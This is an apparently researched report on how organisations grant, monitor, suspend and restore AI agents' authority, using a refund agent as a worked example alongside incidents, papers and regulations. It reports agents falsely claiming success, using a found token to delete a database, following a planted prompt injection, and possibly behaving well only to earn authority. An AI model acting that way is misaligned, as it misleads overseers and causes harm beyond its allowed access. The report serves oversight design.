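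The software hadn't changed, but hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The study did not measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct, and some patients may have missed an early warning because of the pause. Pausing the alerts was still reasonable, because staff had too little time to assess them.

The last kind of trigger matters because an agent's own reports are a poor substitute for monitoring. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 computer tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings. It failed 71 of them, and in 64 of those (90%) it finished by claiming success. It never used the command for reporting failure. The researchers found no sign of deliberate deception, but an organization that relied on such reports would miss most failures.

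If the refund agent's payment log stops arriving, the agent should go back to drafting within minutes, even if the likely cause is a full disk. California has started to close a gap in its monitoring of driverless cars. The DMV used to learn about cars stuck in traffic from social media and news reports, but companies must now report these stops, including whether several of their cars stopped at once.

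### A cumulative alarm for the refund agent

A shop that waits for a monthly error report may react weeks late. If it reacts to every error, it will keep interrupting a good agent. A cumulative sum (CUSUM), a running score that hospitals use to monitor surgeons, avoids both problems.

Suppose the shop accepts one wrong refund in 1,000 and wants to know quickly if the rate rises to five in 1,000. The scoring rule in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* then works as follows:

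1. The total starts at zero.
2. Each wrong refund adds ln(0.005/0.001), which is ln 5, or about 1.61.
3. Each correct refund subtracts ln(0.999/0.995), or about 0.004.
4. The total never falls below zero.
5. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 3.

Each score reflects how much more likely that result is at the bad rate than at the accepted rate. A total of 3 means the recent run of refunds is about 20 times as likely at the bad rate, since e³ is about 20.

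About 400 correct refunds offset one error. The alarm goes off after two errors within about 50 cases or three within about 450.

The floor at zero prevents the agent from building up credit. Without it, 3,000 correct refunds would bring the total down to −12, and the agent could then make nine errors in a row without setting off the alarm. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared a CUSUM with a popular surgical chart that allows credit to build up. In one simulation, a surgeon with a normal record lost six patients in a row. By the next patient, the CUSUM had signalled in every run, while the other chart was signalling in only 32%.

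The shop can move the threshold. These are approximate averages for an alarm that starts from zero:

| Threshold | Quickest way to reach it | Cases between false alarms (rate stays at 1 in 1,000) | Cases before a true alarm (rate is 5 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two errors within about 300 cases | 4,800 | 450 |
| 3 | Two errors within about 50 cases | 11,500 | 640 |
| 4 | Three errors within about 200 cases | 35,000 | 880 |

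At 100 refunds a day, a threshold of 3 gives a false alarm about every four months and detects the bad rate in a little over six days, during which the agent makes about three wrong refunds. A threshold of 4 gives one false alarm a year, but allows about one more wrong refund whenever the agent actually gets worse.

With a $50 refund limit, that extra mistake costs at most about $50, while each false alarm might put an employee back on approvals for a week, which is more than six hours' work at 33 seconds a draft. The shop should therefore probably choose a threshold of 4. With a $5,000 limit, the mistake could cost $5,000, and a lower threshold would be worth the interruptions.

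The alarm is much slower when the shop guesses the bad rate wrong. If the agent's error rate only doubles to two in 1,000, the alarm takes about 2,900 cases on average, or a month, to reach a threshold of 3. *Many Steps into One* (2026) uses this kind of alarm to retire routines that an agent has stored for reuse. It cites earlier work showing that this delay can exceed the time between false alarms.

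Missed errors are worse. If the shop notices only one wrong refund in ten, an agent at the bad rate appears to make one error in 2,000 cases, and the alarm takes about 53,000 cases, or nearly a year and a half, to sound. The shop should therefore have an employee thoroughly check a random sample of refunds and run the alarm on that sample. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests tracking human corrections as another signal, which would suit the drafting stage.

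A similar alarm can stop an agent partway through a task. Kumar and colleagues scored each step of their agent's work for signs of trouble, such as repeated changes of plan and long reasoning. When false alarms were limited to 10% of successful runs, the alarm caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended. With a 20% limit, it caught 56%. The method was weak on failures that happened quickly and with few warning signs, so it might well have missed the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

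No version of the refund alarm goes off after a single error, however large, so the shop needs a separate trigger for severe events, such as any payment above the limit or any attempt to use another account's credentials.

### Cutting quickly and restoring slowly

The evidence favours cutting an agent's authority quickly and restoring it slowly. Two errors in 50 cases are enough to suspect that the agent has got worse, but it takes about 3,000 clean cases to show that its error rate is below one in 1,000. Delay can also be very expensive. Knight's staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and one attempted fix spread the fault. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) says that tasks with irreversible effects need stricter limits than tasks such as drafting an email.

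But a rule that always restores authority slowly can penalize an agent for bad luck. Suppose an agent's error rate is exactly one in 1,000, and after every alarm the shop requires 2,995 refunds in a row without an error. At 100 refunds a day, the agent would work alone for about four months between false alarms and then need more than six months, on average, to meet the requirement. It would spend over half its time without authority even though its error rate never changed.

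False alarms are rare for an agent with a comfortable margin. If it makes one mistake in 10,000 refunds, a threshold of 3 gives a false alarm about once in 45 years.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what replaces the agent. If clerks working alone get five refunds in 1,000 wrong, a month of 3,000 refunds will contain about 15 mistakes instead of the agent's three. Even if the alarm is true and the agent now gets five in 1,000 wrong, the clerks do no better. Restoring approval would be better than withdrawing the agent, because if a reviewer catches 39% of the mistakes in its drafts, about three in 1,000 get through.

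Metro's passengers waited fifteen years for automatic trains after a crash that the driving software had not caused. Tomašev and colleagues note that people quickly stop trusting automation after an unexpected error, which suggests that overreactions like Metro's will be common.

Cutting an agent's authority before investigating makes sense when the harm is growing by the minute or cannot be undone, provided that the fallback is safe. If the fallback is itself dangerous, as it was for troops who depended on the Patriot against missiles, it is better to remove only the smallest part of the authority that contains the fault. The slow return should apply to confirmed faults. If an investigation finds that two errors were unrelated and neither points to a wider problem, the shop can reset the total to zero and restore the agent's authority within days. Steiner and Woodall describe the same practice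 for surgeons, where each signal is followed by an investigation and then a reset.

The shop should write down in advance what counts as unrelated, because a manager who wants the agent back will be tempted to explain away every alarm.

### Choosing a fallback state

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

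Referring a decision to a person is a sensible fallback when one car can't resolve a situation, but waits grow when many cars need help at once. Suppose 20 staff can each answer two requests a minute. A single request gets an answer in about 30 seconds, but if 500 cars send requests at once, the last one waits more than 12 minutes, possibly in a traffic lane. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, pointed out that some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the more serious possibility of hundreds of stalled robotaxis after an earthquake or during a fire.

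A fallback state has to work when every copy of the agent enters it at once, and it has to suit the situation that triggered it. Cruise's car was designed to pull over after a collision, but it dragged a pedestrian while doing so.

The refund agent has an easier fallback, because a customer can usually wait a day for money. But a shop with 1,000 refunds a day can't return them all to one employee. It could send the employee only the largest 100 and hold the rest while telling customers about the delay. If the fault affects only unusual claims, a fixed rule could still pay the simplest refunds, such as those for orders the courier has recorded as lost.

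Someone must also still be able to do the work. The shop should know how many employees it could call on at short notice, counting only those who still handle disputed claims regularly and not those who last handled one two years ago.

### Stopping the agent and its unfinished tasks

Suppose the shop cuts off the agent just after it has sent a refund but before it has marked the order as refunded. An employee who takes over may pay the customer again. If the agent marks orders first and pays afterwards, the customer may get nothing. A stop in this order reduces both risks:

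1. Block new payments in the payment system, which the agent does not control.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials, and replace any others it could have read.
3. Cancel payments that the agent has approved but the bank has not yet sent.
4. Use the bank's records, not the agent's account of its work, to list the tasks it left unfinished.
5. Have an employee finish, cancel or reverse each one.

The second step must cover more than the agent's own login, because an agent may use a token it found elsewhere, as happened at PocketOS.

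*The Agent Access Model*, a proposal by Silverlock published by Cloudflare, would give each task its own credential, which expires no later than the task ends, so a forgotten credential would become harmless within minutes or hours. The proposal also reduces authority automatically during a task. In its main example, an agent compares a payment company's confidential report with a firm's ledgers. When the agent requests the report, it loses the ability to contact outsiders before it sees the contents. It later reads an instruction planted in a ledger to send account records to a supplier, but the software blocks it from doing so. Lost authority returns only in a newly authorised task.

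This protects data even if the agent is fooled, but Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will also block harmless work. For example, an agent with a legitimate question for the payment company would have to wait for a new task.

Queued work needs to be checked again before it runs, because the agent's authority may have been reduced since the work was approved. In an example from Shajari, a trading agent's order is approved under version 41 of the agent's authority and then waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, the agent's trading limit is lowered and the version becomes 42. The system rejects the old order, which then needs a new approval under the lower limit. Without this check, the agent could keep trading at the old limit until the queue was empty.

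Trading firms in Europe already need an emergency stop of this kind. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and to identify which program and which trader or client is responsible for each order. *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, confirms that firms must be able to cancel orders on any or all trading venues.

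The "any or all" wording means that a firm that can trace its orders can stop one faulty program and leave the others running. How much to stop depends on where the fault lies. If one shop's order database is out of date, only that shop's agent needs to stop. If the fault could be in the model or in shared instructions, every copy should lose the affected power until someone has checked. The copies can often keep harmless powers, such as reading orders and drafting replies.

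Cancelling an agent's pending actions does not repair the effects of those it has already completed. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports on a study of 25 technology and security leaders, 11 of whom admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what agents had done across their systems. A firm with such gaps could restore the agent and still not know which customer records to correct.

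### Rehearsing the stop and the restart

Only four of the 25 leaders had ever tested their response to an incident involving AI. But an emergency stop is software too, so it can have faults that nobody finds until they use it.

On 5 December 2025, engineers at the internet company Cloudflare (2025) used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool. They followed the standard procedure and had used the switch successfully before, but never on the type of rule involved here. The switch exposed an error that had been in the code for years. The change reached the whole network within seconds, and websites behind about 28% of the traffic Cloudflare handles began to fail. Restoring service took about 25 minutes.

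Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still argues for kill switches, because every large system will eventually do something its builders did not expect. The outage is a stronger reason to rehearse using a kill switch than to go without one. When a minute's delay would do little harm, which was not the case at Knight, operators can also try the stop on one copy before applying it to the rest.

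A rehearsal should include the restart. In June 2025, a faulty policy change crashed part of Google's cloud service around the world. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40, according to Google's incident report, reproduced by the software company Ventrata. But in some large regions, so many programs restarted together that they overloaded their shared database. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, calls this a classic case of saturation. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo told its cars to park and then brought them back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports.

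The refund agent could cause a smaller version of this problem. After a week's suspension, about 700 refunds will be waiting. If the repair has failed and the agent still gets five in 1,000 wrong, it could pay all 700 in the first minute and send out three or four wrong refunds before anyone could check one. The shop could instead release 100 a day and have an employee check each batch.

### Conditions for restoration

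The evidence required for restoration should match the trigger:

- After a severe event, the shop should be able to reproduce the fault in a test and show that the correction prevents it.
- After a rise in errors, it needs a new run of cases, because a plausible explanation does not show that the rate has fallen.
- After a change in operating conditions, it can wait for the old conditions to return or test the agent under the new ones.
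- After a loss of honest reporting, it needs evidence from someone else, since the operator's own figures are now in doubt.

California's new rules let a company ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem. Relying on the company's data is reasonable after a software fault, but it would have been weak protection against Cruise, which had left the dragging out of a federal report.

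A restriction should also have a review date, when someone has to explain why it is still necessary. This might have shortened Metro's long period of manual driving. If the review doesn't take place, the restriction should stay, because the machine may still be faulty.

### Who should hold the power to stop?

The operator usually knows most about the machine and can stop it fastest, but often loses money by doing so. Suppose the refund agent saves a shop $300 a day and the manager suspects a fault that would cost customers $1,000 a day in refused claims. Stopping the agent would save customers more than the shop would lose, but a manager who answers only for the shop's costs would keep it running.

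Automatic triggers reduce this conflict because the shop sets them before it knows whom they will inconvenience. They work only if the manager cannot quietly raise the threshold after an alarm. Someone outside the manager's chain of command also needs direct access to the agent's logs and the power to stop it, for faults that no trigger covers.

An outsider may have the opposite bias. After the Patriot shootdowns, the US Air Force decided whether the batteries could fire. Its pilots were at risk from the batteries, while troops on the ground were at risk from the missiles. A regulator can likewise expect more blame for an accident it allowed than for benefits it delayed. Outside control is therefore safest when whoever can stop the system must also consider what will replace it.

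More people can also be allowed to stop a system than to restart it. In California, local emergency officials can now order driverless cars out of an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV. A fire chief can tell that a car is in the way without understanding its software. By the same reasoning, any employee at the shop should be able to pause the agent's payments, but restoring them should require approval from someone whose bonus does not depend on the result.

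Some people will misuse a stop that is easy to trigger. In 2023 activists stopped driverless cars in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their hoods. A fraudster who would rather deal with a tired clerk than the agent could file false complaints to set off the refund alarm. The shop should verify each reported error before adding it to the total, unless the possible loss is too large to risk the delay.

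## What do current schemes and rules for AI agents require?

Several schemes published in 2026 would raise and lower an AI agent's authority based on evidence, but none of their thresholds have yet been shown to be right in real use. Most laws and guidance leave the thresholds to the organisation using the agent. The EU's AI Act has detailed binding duties, but they cover only high-risk uses and start in December 2027.

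### Authority that follows the evidence

Shajari's scheme, introduced earlier for its distinction between valid evidence and evidence that still applies, works as follows:

1. The owner sets a ceiling that the agent can never exceed.
2. Software checks whether each piece of evidence is still valid and applies to current conditions.
3. The evidence that passes supports claims, such as "this agent can trade safely alone".
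4. The owner's policy turns those claims into current limits, at or below the ceiling.
5. When something relevant changes, the software repeats steps 2 to 4 and rejects approvals issued under the old limits.

In the prototype, a trading agent had a ceiling of $30,000 per order, and the policy let it place orders of up to $10,000 on its own. The test then switched the market from normal to unfamiliar conditions. The software stopped the agent's live trading and let it only propose simulated orders of up to $1,000, which needed a person's approval. When the market returned to normal, the software restored the earlier authority. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect, as intended, because a system that reacted to every change would keep interrupting the agent.

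These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that $10,000 or $1,000 is a sensible limit. In another test, a cautious policy and a more tolerant one received the same facts. The cautious policy cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, while the other allowed live orders of up to $5,000, and the scheme can't determine which was right.

Shajari designed the scheme, the software and the tests. During the tests, the software received a signal when the market had changed, but a real firm would have to detect the change itself. The prototype also never raised an agent's authority above its starting level. Shajari suggests granting each additional power separately, so that an agent could earn permission to make small trades in a few widely traded shares without also gaining permission to borrow money. Success in simulated trading would be only part of the evidence, because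 a simulation may not show how the agent's own orders move real prices.

### A ceiling the agent cannot raise

An agent produces much of the evidence about itself, so it could behave well only until it has earned enough authority. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) addresses this by setting a limit on the agent's authority that no evidence can raise.

Suppose a shop raises its refund agent's limit tenfold after each clean run, starting at $50. After three clean runs the limit is $50,000, even if the agent, or a fraudster choosing its cases, produced those runs to raise the limit. A fixed ceiling of $500 would cap the shop's loss on any one refund at $500, however misleading the record. The paper proves that the agent's effects stay within the ceiling even when the evidence is entirely compromised. Making authority expire does not give the same protection, because the agent can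 regain it by repeating the behaviour that earned it.

The proof is useful only if the software enforces the ceiling, and the ceiling has to limit total spending as well as each payment. The owner still has to set it, and should base it on what the shop can afford to lose rather than on the agent's record, because its purpose is to protect the shop if that record is misleading.

### Levels for coding agents

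Khan and Kumar, who built the compact log for coding agents described earlier, also propose five levels of authority. An agent would qualify separately for each class of task:

| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Propose code | None |
| L1 | Edit files with approval | A log that separates requested edits from completed ones |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Every claim of completion is verified or flagged; no leaked credentials |
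| L3 | Run several sessions or agents that build on each other's work | Every hand-off is traceable; at least 95% of completion claims are verified |
| L4 | Merge and deploy code unattended, within a policy | Signed records of where each change came from; results checked against known answers |

The agent would lose a level automatically if its results got worse. For example, a company could rerun saved tasks after a model upgrade and demote the agent if it handed back more unchecked work than before.

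Khan and Kumar have measured how far one developer's coding agent was from the targets, but they have not built the gates or the automatic demotion. Only 42% of the agent's completion claims after edits were backed by a check, compared with the 95% proposed for L3. After correcting for classification errors, they estimate that 23% (plausible range 17% to 36%) of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit.

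The targets are labelled proposals and are not derived from the harm that an unchecked change could do. The measuring tool isn't ready either, because it counts a check even when the check fails. An agent that saw its tests fail and declared success would count as verified.

Khan and Kumar's audit implies that the tool also makes the opposite error, labeling about 5.5% of properly checked episodes as unchecked. If the same rate applied to completion claims, an agent that checked everything would score about 94.5% and narrowly miss the 95% target for L3. This figure is rough because the audit covered only 60 episodes of the final version, but a 95% target needs a more accurate tool.

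### Delegation as a written requirement

Arora and colleagues, whose hospital discharge agent appeared earlier, want a team to write one document that justifies using an agent at all and another that sets out what the agent may do.

The other example is an agent that would comment on proposed code changes. It fails four of the six criteria in the first document, because the steps are predictable, the input is orderly, the agent would only need to read code, and the expected gain is small. The team should therefore use a simpler program that gets comments from a model. This screening can keep a company from having to govern an agent it doesn't need.

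The second document includes conditions for stopping, such as a maximum number of attempts. It also requires new tests after a model upgrade. The hospital would have to test whether the discharge instructions are accurate, whether the agent still stays within its tiers, and whether it still refers unresolved conflicts to a clinician. These tests could catch a new model that writes better instructions but has started sending them to patients without permission.

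Nobody has yet tested these documents on a working system. Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners and used two illustrative examples. The thresholds, such as a 20% reduction in delays, are also illustrative. The scheme is better at holding an agent's authority steady than at raising it, since it does not specify what evidence would let an agent carry out an action it could previously only propose.

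Besides the data-engineering agent mentioned earlier, Zheng and colleagues describe another deployed agent, which helps engineers use about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it give advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well. That is a good reason for a limit. But the scheme leaves the central question, whether the risk is acceptable, to the company's existing risk questionnaire, and the paper reports no comparison of results at different permission levels.

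### What binds or guides deployers

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Before selling one, the provider must have it assessed against the Act's requirements, and for most of the uses the Act lists, the provider can do the assessment itself. The provider must also design the system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it.

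An organisation that uses such a system must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk;
- report any serious incident immediately.

The provider must normally report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

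The Act therefore sets a gate and a trigger, but no maximum failure rate. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

An ordinary refund agent, or a coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database, would probably not count as high-risk, so these duties would not apply to it even though it can do a lot of financial damage.

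Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access from the start, decide when a person must approve its actions, test it before release, introduce it gradually and monitor it afterwards. The guidance is voluntary, and each organisation sets its own thresholds.

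The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, is also voluntary but more detailed. Under the playbook, a company keeps one authorisation record for each agent system, with a named person responsible for live supervision and another for accepting the risk. Before launch, the company must show that it can pause the agent and revoke its access. Giving an agent more authority requires new evidence and new signatures. Incidents, new tools and a wider scope trigger a fresh review, but the company sets its own limit on errors.

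The playbook also treats some behaviour as grounds for immediate containment, such as an agent collecting unusual credentials or trying to influence what its supervisors see. These triggers don't depend on a failure rate, so a company could adopt them on the first day.

In the United States, the main recent commitments are voluntary and apply to AI developers. The White House announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so for the first month the auditors may have little to check the companies against except the companies' own rules.

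Outside checks would still be an improvement. The 2025 AI Agent Index, cited by Arora and colleagues, found that 25 of 30 deployed agents had no disclosed internal safety evaluations and 23 had no third-party testing.

| Scheme or rule | Gate | Trigger | Who sets the numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shajari | Evidence applies to current conditions | Evidence stops applying | The owner |
| Khan and Kumar | Evidence for each level | Results get worse | Proposed in the paper |
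| Arora and colleagues | Case for using an agent; tests after upgrades | Written stop conditions | The team, in advance |
| World Economic Forum | Evidence and signatures | Incidents, unusual behaviour, changes | The company |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Assessment before sale | Suspected risk or serious incident | Mostly the company |
| Singapore's guidance | Testing before release | Problems found by monitoring | The company |
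| US commitments | Standards not yet due | Standards not yet due | Not yet settled |

### Two thresholds for whole models

Two decisions in 2026 did not wait for an accident. Both concerned models, not the permissions of one agent.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, which is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

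A threshold based on expectations is hard for outsiders to check because it depends on a forecast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models before release, and said it did not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

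In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Developers therefore have no public list of conditions like the one the FAA gave Boeing, and others cannot easily judge whether the withdrawal was justified or what should trigger another one.

A shop whose refund agent ran on one of the withdrawn models would have had to switch models or give the work back to employees for 19 days, no matter how good the agent's record was. The models' return also did not show that the agent should be allowed to pay $500 refunds. The same model may draft letters at one company and change live databases at another, so each company needs its own limits.

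### Do these schemes slow useful work?

Meeting these requirements takes staff time and delays giving an agent more authority. If a shop reviews 3,000 drafts before letting its agent pay small refunds alone, at 33 seconds each, an employee spends about 27 hours on them. Written justifications, attack tests and new tests after each model upgrade take more time. Tomašev and colleagues point out that for high-consequence tasks, the cost of rigorous monitoring can make a person cheaper than an agent.

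One reply is that an approval gate need not stop the work, because the agent can keep drafting while people review. The checks can also vary with the risk. Arora and colleagues would require only basic limits for a low-risk programming tool and much stronger assurance in a hospital. The World Economic Forum advises companies to start with reversible tasks they can deploy within weeks, and to record the expected benefit so they can compare it with the cost of governance.

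The playbook also aims for faster deployment. That is plausible, since a company that has agreed on its rules need not debate each new agent from scratch, but it has not been measured. Shajari's software recalculates an agent's authority in under four millionths of a second, so the delay would come from gathering the evidence. Shajari did not measure how much legitimate work the scheme would interrupt.

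For refunds of a few dollars, a payment cap and occasional checks are probably enough, and a five-level scheme would cost more than it saved. The calculation is different for actions that nobody can undo. If showing that an agent can safely sign hospital discharge orders costs more than having a doctor sign them, the doctor should keep signing them.
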